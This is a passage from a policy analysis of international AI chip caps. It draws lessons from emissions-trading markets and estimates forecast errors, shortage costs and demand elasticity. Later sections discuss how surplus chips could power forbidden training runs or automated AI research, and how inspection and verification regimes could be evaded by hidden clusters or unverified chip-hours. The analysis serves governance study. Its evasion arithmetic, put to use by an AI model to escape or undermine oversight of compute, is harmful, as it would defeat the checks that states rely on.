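Governments have based caps on uncertain forecasts before, mostly for pollution. In emissions markets, a regulator issues a fixed number of allowances, each covering about a tonne of emissions, and companies trade them. The price shows how tight the cap is.

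The European Union's carbon market began with a trial period from 2005 to 2007. Governments had poor records of past emissions, relied heavily on companies' own projections, and issued a few percent more allowances than companies needed. When the first verified figures came out in April 2006, the price fell by more than half within weeks, from about €30 a tonne. By 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't save spare allowances for the next period. The price later fell similarly after a recession had cut industrial output, from above €20 in early 2011 to below €4 in 2013 (Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, *Expecting the Unexpected*, 2019).

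The northeastern states in the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative set their cap on power plant emissions much too high. The cap allowed 188 million short tons of carbon dioxide a year from 2009, but emissions averaged about 126 million over the first three years, a third less. Cheap natural gas had displaced coal and oil, and people used less electricity than the states had expected. The states later lowered the cap.

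Southern California's RECLAIM market, which limits nitrogen oxides from power plants and factories, opened in 1994 with more credits than companies needed, and the number of credits shrank each year. Since credits were cheap, many companies put off buying pollution controls. Then California's electricity crisis in 2000 forced local power plants to run much more than usual, and emissions exceeded the year's credits by nearly a fifth. The average credit price rose from a few thousand dollars a ton to about $45,000. Companies couldn't use credits saved from earlier years, and new pollution controls took too long to install.

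The forecasting errors in these markets were small compared with those in AI. A surplus of a few percent made European allowances worthless, and a shortage of less than a fifth raised RECLAIM's prices more than tenfold.

### Why a cap tends to end up loose or tight

Borenstein and colleagues use California's greenhouse gas market to explain why this happens so often. The market opened in 2013 with a cap on total emissions through 2020, a minimum price for allowances, and a reserve of extra allowances for sale if the price reached about $40 to $50. They asked what a regulator could have predicted from data available in 2012.

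They first used trends in driving, electricity use, industry, fuel prices and economic output to estimate emissions without the cap. Across 1,000 runs of the model, covered emissions over the eight years averaged 2,463 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 183 million. They then subtracted the cuts that would happen whatever the allowance price was, such as those from fuel-economy rules and requirements to buy renewable power. Finally, they estimated how much people and companies would cut in response to the price.

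The price turned out to have little effect on emissions. The minimum price would reduce them by about 18 million tonnes over eight years, and the highest price the program allowed would reduce them by about 54 million. Moving the price across its whole range would therefore change emissions by only about 35 million tonnes, a fifth of one standard deviation. The price would settle between the two limits only if actual emissions landed in that narrow band.

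They estimated a 95% chance that the price would stay at or near the minimum, a 4% chance that it would reach or exceed the reserve, and less than a 1% chance of anything in between. In the 21 auctions through 2017, the price averaged 67 cents above the minimum.

Borenstein and colleagues tested whether California had simply set its cap too high by trying every cap from 2,000 to 3,000 million tonnes, in steps of one million. The best had only an 8% chance of producing a price between the floor and the ceiling. Extending the market to 2030, with a much tighter cap and more time for people to adapt, raised the chance to 20%. A better forecast of the average would have made the cap less likely to be loose, but more likely to be tight. They conclude that other greenhouse gas markets probably have the same problem.

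### How far this carries over to chips

Demand for computing is much harder to forecast than California's emissions, whose standard deviation was only 7% of the total. But it seems to respond far more to price, if Exponential View's elasticity estimate of 1.2 to 1.8 is even roughly right.

To see which effect wins, suppose that the parties would accept anything from no price rise to a doubling. The cap then has a moderate outcome if the required stock at the uncapped price comes out somewhere between the cap and 2^*ε* times the cap, where *ε* is the elasticity. If it comes out lower, the cap is loose, and if it comes out higher, the price more than doubles. Suppose also that errors are as likely to be a given factor too high as too low, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor *f*. For a cap placed as well as possible, the chance of a moderate outcome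 is

2Φ(*ε* ln 2 / (2 ln *f*)) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *x* standard deviations above its average.

| Price elasticity | Chance if *f* = 2 | Chance if *f* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 13% |
| 1.2 | 45% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 63% | 43% |

With the published elasticities, a well-placed chip cap has a 30% to 63% chance of a moderate outcome, far higher than California's 8%. But these elasticities are probably too high, and they apply only to tokens, while many chips are used for other work. At an elasticity of 0.5, the cap would most likely be clearly loose or clearly tight, as in California.

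The rules of the agreement could also make demand less responsive to price. In California, the fuel-economy and renewable-power rules forced many of the emissions cuts that a higher allowance price would otherwise have caused. When Borenstein and colleagues removed those rules from the model, the chance of a price between the floor and the ceiling rose from under 1% to 8%, even with the original cap. A chip agreement might reserve computing for hospitals, governments or particular countries. Those users would have little reason to cut back when prices rose, so everyone else would have to cut back more.

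California let companies save allowances, so those left over from a mild year could help cover a bad one later in the eight-year period. Unused computing capacity can't be saved, so a chip cap has to fit demand at every moment. That makes it more like RECLAIM, although operators can postpone some work by a few hours.

Scarcity would also push operators to use chips more efficiently. But a tight cap slows the arrival of better hardware, so total efficiency might not rise faster than in a growing market.

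So the finding of Borenstein and colleagues applies to chip caps in a weaker form. A moderate outcome is possible, but the parties shouldn't count on it and should expect to need a way to correct the cap later.

### Error factors for one, two and three years

A general method for estimating forecast errors comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They took cost records for 53 technologies, pretended to stand at various dates in the past, and forecast later costs by extending the recent trend. This gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with what happened. They modeled the logarithm of cost as a random walk, in which each year's change is the average trend plus a random shock. If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* past changes, the variance of the error after *t* years is

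*K*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first term comes from shocks that add up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. With only five years of data, about what exists for modern AI chips, the second term is nearly as large as the first in a four-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-changing technologies are less predictable. A straight line fits the relation fairly well: *K* is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of change, measured in natural logarithms. For something that changes 2.5-fold a year, this gives a *K* of about 0.72. Their formula then implies these one-standard-deviation error factors:

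| Source of *K* | *K* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.38 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Fitted line at 2.5-fold change a year | 0.72 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.83 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 |

This is only an analogy, because the data are costs and the parties need to forecast demand. A 2.5-fold change per year is also slightly faster than that of any technology in the data, and only DNA sequencing comes close. Still, the two-year factors mostly lie between 1.5 and 4, consistent with the record of computing forecasts. The two-year spending forecasts were too low by factors of 1.7 and 2.5, and scaling electricity with the number of virtual machines gave forecasts that were too high by a factor of 1.6. The typical size of these three errors (the root mean square of their logarithms) is a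 factor of about 2.

Three cases are a very small sample, and two come from the same boom. They may also exaggerate the usual error, since people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed. Over the past decade, analysts raised their estimates of the cloud companies' spending by an average of only 33%, according to Barron's, compared with 183% for fiscal 2027.

The required stock is harder to forecast than spending because it depends on both token growth and efficiency. Suppose each has an error factor of 2 after two years. If the two errors are unrelated, the error factor for the required stock is about 2.7, and an error factor of 1.5 in the starting requirement raises it to 2.9. If token use tends to exceed its forecast when efficiency does, the errors partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 and a well-measured starting requirement, the error factor is 2.

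An error factor of 2 therefore seems reasonable for a two-year forecast under good conditions, and a factor of 3 under poor ones. Conditions would be good if the parties had counted the chips, measured what the chips were doing, and had several years of consistent data. The public data of late 2026 are much closer to the poor case. Farmer and Lafond's formula, with five years of data, extends these factors to forecasts of other lengths.

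| Years ahead | Good data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

If the errors follow the assumed bell curve, about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of two of the forecast with good data, or a factor of three with poor data. The low growth case requires a stock of 89 million H100e after two years, so its range is 45 to 178 million with good data and 30 to 267 million with poor data. The middle case requires 313 million, so its range is 157 to 626 million with good data and 104 to 939 million with poor data.

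About one outcome in six would still exceed the top of each range, and very large errors may be more common than a bell curve implies. Under that curve, an error like the one about internet traffic should almost never happen, even with a factor of 3. Errors can also persist. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. The parties therefore can't assume that a forecast that is too low one year will be offset by one that is too high the next.

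## What a cap set too low costs

When forecasts can be off by a factor of two or three, even a carefully chosen cap could be well below the required stock. Buyers would then want more computing than the permitted chips can supply. Either the price would rise until enough buyers gave up, or providers would ration computing through quotas, waiting lists and slower replies.

### Shadow price and lost surplus

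The shadow price of a cap is the value of one more permitted chip. It equals what the next buyer in line would pay for the chip's work, minus what the chip costs to buy and run. A cap that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero.

The lost surplus is the sum of these differences over all the chips the cap keeps out. The most valuable of them would have been worth the full shadow price, while the least valuable would barely have covered its own cost. For a small shortfall, with *ε* again standing for the price elasticity of demand,

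lost surplus ≈ cost per chip × shortfall² / (2 × *ε* × required stock)

Doubling the shortfall roughly quadruples the loss, and halving the elasticity doubles it.

Suppose one H100e costs $10,000 a year. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about $33,000 for each of the roughly 30 million H100e added that year. That is nearly $7,000 a year over five years, and power, staff and a return for investors could plausibly make up the rest of the $10,000. Suppose also that the cap is 100 million H100e and the required stock follows the middle growth case, reaching 125 million after one year and 313 million after two.

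| Required stock (million H100e) | Elasticity | Price, as a multiple of cost | Shadow price per H100e per year | Lost surplus per year | Extra paid to chip owners per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.5 | 1.6 | $5,600 | $63 billion | $560 billion |
| 125 | 1 | 1.25 | $2,500 | $29 billion | $250 billion |
| 125 | 1.8 | 1.1 | $1,300 | $16 billion | $130 billion |
| 313 | 0.5 | 9.8 | $88,000 | $4.5 trillion | $8.8 trillion |
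| 313 | 1 | 3.1 | $21,000 | $1.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 313 | 1.8 | 1.9 | $8,900 | $0.7 trillion | $0.9 trillion |

The fourth row isn't believable as a forecast, because users would have to pay chip owners about an extra 8% of world output, and many would stop buying long before that. But the table does show how quickly the loss grows. At an elasticity of 1, the shortfall grows 8.5-fold between the first year and the second, and the lost surplus grows about 50-fold.

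Users bear the amounts in both of the last two columns, but only the lost surplus is a loss to the world. The rest is a transfer from users to whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If Google owned the same share of the capped stock, it would collect around $60 billion a year of this transfer in the scenario in the second row.

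These figures assume that the chips go to whoever will pay most. Rationing can cost much more. Suppose five users each want one chip costing $10,000 a year, and would pay up to $50,000, $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $12,000, but the cap allows only four chips. If the price rises, the last user drops out and the lost surplus is $2,000. If a lottery decides, each user is equally likely to go without, and the average loss is $20,400. Losses under quotas and queues fall in between, because people with urgent work can often find a way around them.

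### The shortage of 2026

Buyers of computing faced a mild version of such a shortage in 2026. Epoch AI reported that by May, the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much. Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one of xAI's data centers and part of another, more than it had spent on all its computing in 2025. Anthropic's quotas at busy hours and the long lines for rented chips were part of the same shortage.

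If the shortage caused the whole 30% price rise, buyers would have wanted more computing at the old price than existed, by about 14% if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 or 30% if it is 1. That is about the size of the first-year shortfall in the table.

GPU rents began to fall in the autumn. According to Ornn, a company that tracks rental deals, by late November the rent for Nvidia's B300 had fallen 24% from its October peak, to $10.87 an hour, and the rent for the H200 had fallen 16% from its November peak, to $6.53 (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*). Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

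华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. New supply seems to have been the main reason. Nvidia's partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts of capacity to market, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was building 3 gigawatts. US export rules had freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied that rents were falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips and were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast links. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in that view, but the company was also trying to rent more chips from others.

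The parties could not judge how tight a cap was from any single price index. In mid-October, an index of actual deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A month later, Ornn's figure for the H200 was nearly twice that advertised rate and more than twice the H100 index, although the H200 has the same peak speed and only 1.4 times the memory bandwidth. The indexes must be measuring very different kinds of contract.

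Under a treaty cap, unlike in this shortage, high prices couldn't bring in more chips. In 2026 the stock grew about 2.5-fold and computing still became more expensive. If a cap had held the stock at its end-of-2025 level of 20 million H100e, buyers would have wanted at least 2.5 times as much computing as was available. The price would have had to rise 1.7-fold if the price elasticity of demand were 1.8, 2.5-fold if it were 1, or more than sixfold if it were 0.5. In November 2026 a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for the following February. Under a fixed cap, a buyer could get those chips only if someone else gave up an equal amount of computing.

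### How much less people use when prices rise

The most direct evidence on elasticity comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Several companies often host the same open model on OpenRouter at different prices, so the paper can compare usage across prices while holding model quality constant. It uses 32,539 observations, each covering one host of one model on one day, and adjusts for speed, delay and context length. In its preferred estimate, a host that charges 1% more serves about 1.1% fewer tokens. Without adjusting for the model, the estimate is only 0.55%, because better models both cost more and attract more users.

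But a user whose host raises its price can switch to another host of the same model. Switching wouldn't help if a cap made every host more expensive, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower than 1.1. Demirer and colleagues think it is much lower. Some of the switching they measured was done by OpenRouter's software, which can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

Two other studies of OpenRouter found lower elasticities. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) groups each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and estimates an average elasticity of 0.78. The estimate rises to 1.10 when Lisk assumes a smaller total market, so it isn't very firm. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates about 0.7 for a typical version of a model, using data from February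 2024 to May 2026. It mostly compares expensive versions with cheap ones, because developers rarely change a version's price. If the expensive versions are better in ways that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher.

| Study | What buyers could switch away from | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One host of an open model | 1.1 |
| Lisk | One developer's models in one class | 0.8 to 1.1 |
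| Zhang and colleagues | One version of a model | 0.7 |

Research on ordinary cloud computing suggests a similar range. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013, and newer estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. None of these studies covered AI chips specifically.

Chip demand probably responds less to chip prices than token demand does to token prices, at least at first, because chips are only part of what a token costs. If chip rent makes up half the price of a token, doubling the rent raises the token's price by 50%. Operators could offset some of that increase by moving customers to smaller models.

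An elasticity of about 0.5 seems reasonable for the first year of a binding cap, and perhaps 1 once companies have had time to change how they work. Both are below Exponential View's 1.2 to 1.8, so the first two rows for each year in the table are a better guide than the third. However, an elasticity of 0.5 can't hold up to a price of 9.8 times cost.

### Who goes without

If a cap is set too low, the uses that lose out are those worth little per hour of chip time, and many of these are not cheap for the user. Demirer and colleagues found that people on OpenRouter paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimization. Translators pay little partly because they use small models, which need few chips. A token that sells for a tenth as much and needs a tenth of the computing earns the chip's owner just as much per hour.

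Higher prices from a chip shortage would affect long agent tasks most. At an average price of $2 per million tokens, the earlier 40-step task costs $4 and a chatbot answer costs less than a fifth of a cent. If prices tripled, the task would cost $12 and the answer about half a cent. Few people would stop asking questions over half a cent, but an agent that checks every incoming email or tries five versions of a report might no longer be worth running. Agents that write software probably would be, because programmers' time is expensive. Epoch AI also expects a shortage to affect long-context work most. It expects frontier models to become more expensive for those who can pay, and everyday users to move to smaller models.

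Higher prices can't discourage free users, so the provider decides how much to give them. It can't sell the chip time it uses for free answers. Each chatbot answer costs so little that a provider might keep the chatbot free and limit reasoning and agents, especially if it earns money from advertising.

New companies had trouble getting chips even in the 2026 shortage. 华尔街见闻 reports that for most of the year, large AI developers and cloud companies tied up nearly all new capacity in contracts of up to five years, and the market for shorter rentals almost stopped. SpaceX charged small customers $15 to $15.50 an hour for a Blackwell chip, roughly 25% to 55% more than large customers, before cutting the price to $10 to $12, about what large customers paid. New supply ended that premium within the year, but under a cap the premium could last as long as the shortage.

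If a low cap raised the price of inference, people in poorer countries would lose more than people in rich ones at the same price. An agent that saves an hour of work is worth about $40 where labor costs $40 an hour and about $3 where it costs $3. A price of $4 would shut out the user in the $3 country, while the user in the $40 country would still come out well ahead at $12. Cheap open models reduce this loss, but they run on the same chips, so their price would rise too.

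Training could also take chips away from people using existing models. In December 2026, Musk said SpaceX wanted to rent chips elsewhere to run its Grok models, so that it could train on all the capacity it hadn't rented out at its Colossus 2 data center. Without verification of how chips are used, developers under a cap could also reserve chips for training.

### Whether smaller models make up the difference

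Epoch AI argues that a shortage need not worsen service for everyday users, because small models will soon match today's best. If so, far fewer chips could provide the same quality of service.

Price data partly support this. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability falls about 71% a year. If half of the running example's 50 million H100e serve tokens, and efficiency triples each year, roughly in line with that fall, the same answers would need about 8 million H100e after a year instead of 25 million. Even a headroom of 1 would leave 17 million for new uses.

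Many people also don't use the best models. Demirer and colleagues compared models on an index of benchmark scores. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but half of all tokens came from models at 0.44 or below. The average score of the models used was 0.32 for translation and 0.51 for programming.

The argument is weaker at the top of the market. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that prices halve in about 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and 1.55 years for the middle class, but show no clear trend for flagship models. Buyers also care a great deal about capability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model loses half its share of programming tokens in nine weeks as better models come out, but loses none of its share in translation.

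Programmers would miss out on the better model they would otherwise have had, and a smaller model can't replace it. They wouldn't lose something they have now. They leave an old model because a better one exists, and if none appeared, most would keep using the old one.

The parties also shouldn't assume that efficiency will keep tripling if they restrict the work that has been driving it. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of capability falls because developers release new versions, while the prices of existing versions hardly fall. An agreement that stopped most training could therefore stop much of this progress. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers could still train models below its limits, which might be enough to compress an existing model into a smaller one. Better software and newer chips would also make old models cheaper to run.

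### Present services and future growth

A cap with a headroom of 1 or more removes no chips, so existing users lose service only if someone outbids them. Most of the loss is growth that doesn't happen, and the available estimates provide much less information about that.

Revenue gives a rough estimate of how much users benefit from present AI services. If demand is linear, users' surplus is revenue / (2*ε*), where *ε* is the elasticity of demand. Generative AI's annualized revenue of $175 billion then implies a surplus of about $80 billion a year at an elasticity of 1.1, or $175 billion at 0.5. This estimate excludes the benefit to people who use AI for free and the value of chips that do other work. At $10,000 each, 50 million H100e cost $500 billion a year, nearly three times that revenue. Recommenders, training and bets on future sales account for much of the difference, so part of the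 demand for chips reflects investors' hopes rather than present use.

Figures for AI's contribution to economic output often measure spending on construction rather than the benefits of using what is built. For example, Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment, such as spending on data centers and equipment, contributed about one percentage point to US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. A tight cap would quickly end much of that spending, though some of the money would go into other investments instead.

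Future growth could be worth far more than present services. At an elasticity of 1, the lost surplus in the second year is $1.4 trillion, more than 1% of world output, and all of it comes from uses beyond those the original 50 million H100e served. This figure includes only what buyers would pay, so it omits benefits to others, such as an earlier medical discovery. In the low growth case, however, the required stock after two years is 89 million H100e, and the same cap causes no loss. Even a good elasticity estimate could not settle the value of lost growth, because that value depends so heavily on the demand forecast.

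### Safety research and consent

Supporters of a cap usually want it to give AI safety research more time. That research also needs chips, both to run experiments and to test models already in use. If a low cap doubles chip rents, a university group with a fixed budget can rent only half as much computing time, while a company can pass the cost on to its customers. Inspectors also need chips if they check declared workloads by rerunning them.

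The parties could protect safety research by reserving a small share of the chips for it, which would leave almost as many for everyone else. One percent of a 100 million H100e cap is 1 million H100e, about as much as Meta Superintelligence Labs had at the end of 2025. Deciding who qualifies would be harder, because much safety research also makes models more useful, and companies would have a strong reason to relabel their projects as safety research.

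A high shadow price also makes the agreement harder to keep. At $21,000 per H100e per year, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e would be worth about $2.1 billion a year to its owner after running costs. Governments would have the same incentive, and the country with the most unmet demand would gain most by leaving. Voters would see higher prices and tighter quotas long before any benefit from an averted disaster. Chip owners would be the main group with a financial reason to defend the cap. Their profits would come from what everyone else pays, including users in countries that own few chips, and those countries might reasonably ask why they should sign.

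## What a cap set too high permits

A cap above the required stock spares users those losses but permits surplus chips. In the low growth case, permitted uses need 67 million H100e after one year, so a cap of 100 million would permit 33 million more than that. Surplus chips can be used to train the models that an agreement forbids, or to run AI systems that do AI research, whereas surplus allowances in the emissions markets mostly just became cheap.

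Owners wouldn't leave many chips idle for long. At $10,000 a year each, 5 million spare H100e cost $50 billion a year, so owners would normally cut prices until somebody rented them. But a developer or government with a restricted project might need the chips for only a few days.

### From spare chips to a training run

Suppose 5 million H100e are idle, a tenth of the running example's starting stock. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might reach 40% of that:

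5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

At that rate the chips would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about eight minutes. They would take about three days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists. Using the chips for three days would cost about $400 million.

| Idle H100e | Share of the 50 million baseline | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
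|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 10% | 8 minutes | 3 days |
| 500,000 | 1% | 83 minutes | 29 days |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 14 hours | 290 days |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 6 days | 8 years |

No real run would finish in eight minutes. Training adjusts the model's parameters many times, and each adjustment has to wait for the one before. If a run needs 50,000 adjustments and each takes at least a second, it lasts at least about 14 hours, however many chips it has. Developers also need time to prepare data and test their code, and some of the spare chips might be old or not yet installed. But training at 8-bit precision could nearly halve the times in the table.

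The biggest simplifying assumption is that all the chips work together. The largest data center that Epoch AI lists has about 700,000 H100e, so 5 million would need at least eight sites of that size, and links between sites are far slower than links within one. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. That gap may close. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one.

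But a violator wouldn't need to link sites. By the same arithmetic, the 700,000 H100e at that one site could reach 10^24 FLOP in an hour and 5 × 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

The parties could instead try to set the cap so low that nobody could finish a forbidden run in a given time:

largest stock = FLOP limit / (FLOP/s per H100e × share of peak speed reached × time)

The stock would have to stay below about 80 H100e to keep a run of 10^24 FLOP from finishing within a year, and below about 40,000 H100e for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The base case of the earlier conversion needed 6.4 million H100e just to serve tokens. A cap that leaves room for today's inference therefore cannot prevent either run by itself, and whether the headroom is 1 or 2 makes little difference.

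### How far a party could get by leaving

The size of the chip stock limits how large a training run can be. Frontier runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In three months, 5 million H100e could do about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 30 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and 50 million could do ten times as much.

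Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold difference in chips equals about 1.4 years of growth, and a twofold difference equals about five months. The roughly 125-fold headroom in *AI 2040* equals three years. The resulting models might improve by less than this implies, because training also needs data. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the internet will probably not provide new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace.

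Slack understates what a party could do if it left the agreement, because the party could also take chips away from its ordinary users. Suppose a country holds 40 million H100e under a cap of 100 million. In three months it could perform about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 250 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. With half as many chips, the same computation would take six months, giving other governments three more months to respond.

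A lower cap would barely delay smaller runs. To keep the departing country from finishing a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days, the parties would have had to limit it to about 480,000 H100e, or 1% of the world's baseline stock.

Scher and colleagues concede that the chips their draft leaves in place might let a country build superintelligence before others could stop it. They answer that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would probably be enough. But inspectors can't supervise a country that has expelled them, so stopping it would then depend on enforcement. A smaller stock would give the enforcers more time.

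### Chips as a limit on automated research

Chan and colleagues estimate how many automated researchers one developer, OpenAI, could run. They divide the tokens it can generate in a day by the tokens an AI agent writes in a day of research:

10^13 tokens per day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20 million researchers

The 500,000 figure comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks on which agents worked for up to eight hours. A tenfold error either way would put the number of AI researchers between 2 million and 200 million. If OpenAI generates those tokens on about 0.9 million H100e, half of what it used at the end of 2025, each H100e runs about 23 AI researchers. Five million spare H100e would then run more than 100 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading developers employ in research.

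This estimate assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers reach a new level of ability by using 100 times as much computing power per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks at once. That would reduce the estimate from 100 million researchers to 1 million, which is still a large number.

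A million automated researchers might not achieve much more than 100,000 would. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the means of dividing and coordinating the work. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and the size of a cap may matter most for these.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economists' version of this argument. In the standard formula, each input can only partly replace the other. If both have equal weight,

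speed of progress = (½ × *C*^−0.2 + ½ × *L*^−0.2)^−5

where *C* is computing for experiments and *L* is research labor, each as a multiple of today's level. With *C* fixed at 1 and unlimited labor, progress is 32 times as fast as today, which matches Forethought's limit of about 30.

| Research labor | Speed with today's computing for experiments | Speed with half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
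| 1,000 times today's | 10 times | 6 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times | 16 times |

When labor is plentiful, halving the computing for experiments halves the speed of progress. If this is roughly right, a cap would slow research even if AI systems did all the thinking.

However, the evidence for the formula is thin. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that labor can readily replace computing in one model but hardly at all in another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues think the available data can't settle which model is right. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, but these may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that some innovations help only in large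 training runs, though it calls the evidence for a bottleneck shaky.

If computing for experiments is not a bottleneck, better software could make up for a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research input as physical computing multiplied by efficiency, so tripling efficiency raises research input as much as tripling the number of chips. The model deliberately leaves out computing for experiments and training.

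Chan and colleagues work through a similar case, with AI systems doing all of the research on a roughly constant stock. Software quality *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *E* is research labor, which is proportional to *A* because better software supports more or better automated researchers. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra labor helps, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*. Across three fields of AI research, *λ* averages 1.40 and *β* averages 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, even with no new chips.

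The number of chips still matters in this model, because fewer chips run fewer researchers. Halving the number of chips would stretch the 17 months to about 45 if *λ* is 1.40. That value seems high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work they get done, even though some would duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 0.5, with the same acceleration from one doubling to the next, halving the chips would stretch the 17 months to 24.

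The acceleration is uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval for *λ*/*β* includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. The data also come from years when computing grew quickly, which may make software progress look less dependent on computing growth than it is.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more human labor or computing. By its rough calculation, this would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it has been rising. Freezing the chip stock now would therefore probably slow AI progress, but freezing it after the figure passes 15% might have much less effect.

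### Whether checks on use make slack harmless

If inspectors can tell what every chip is doing, spare chips pose little danger while a party stays in the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is possible for chips in monitored facilities. They would combine inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. Where doubt remained, the operator could cut the power to the whole building. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things governments could verify now or soon.

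Spare chips should be the easiest part of the stock to check, because inspectors only have to confirm that they are switched off. For chips that serve users, inspectors have to understand the work being done.

The rest of the stock is much harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart describe accounting in which a data center records what its chips do, inspectors verify as much of the record as they can, and the operator shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Performing 10^24 FLOP takes about 690,000 H100e-hours at 40% of peak speed, and 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 350 million.

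| Computing capacity checked | Unverified share that equals 10^24 FLOP in a year | Unverified share that equals 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One site with 100,000 H100e | 0.08% | 40% |
| World stock of 50 million H100e | 0.00016% | 0.08% |
| World stock of 100 million H100e | 0.00008% | 0.04% |

The worldwide rows are too strict, because they assume that one violator could use every unverified hour on Earth. But even at a single site, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the computing to rule out a run at the lower limit. Doubling the stock halves the share they can leave unverified. The choice of limit matters more, since the higher one allows 500 times as many unverified hours.

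Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they review need years of research before they can be used. Rerunning declared work, for example, requires a data center that both rival governments trust with their secrets. They also think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In their view, engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues still call verification research nascent.

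A smaller stock would give inspectors fewer sites to visit, but this would save little money. Suppose each site with 100,000 H100e needs 20 inspectors at $500,000 a year each. That comes to $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion a year that the chips cost. A better argument for a tight cap is that it limits the damage if the checks fail. Inspectors without a reliable method can order chips switched off, but switching off chips that serve users would cause the kind of shortage a generous cap was meant to avoid.

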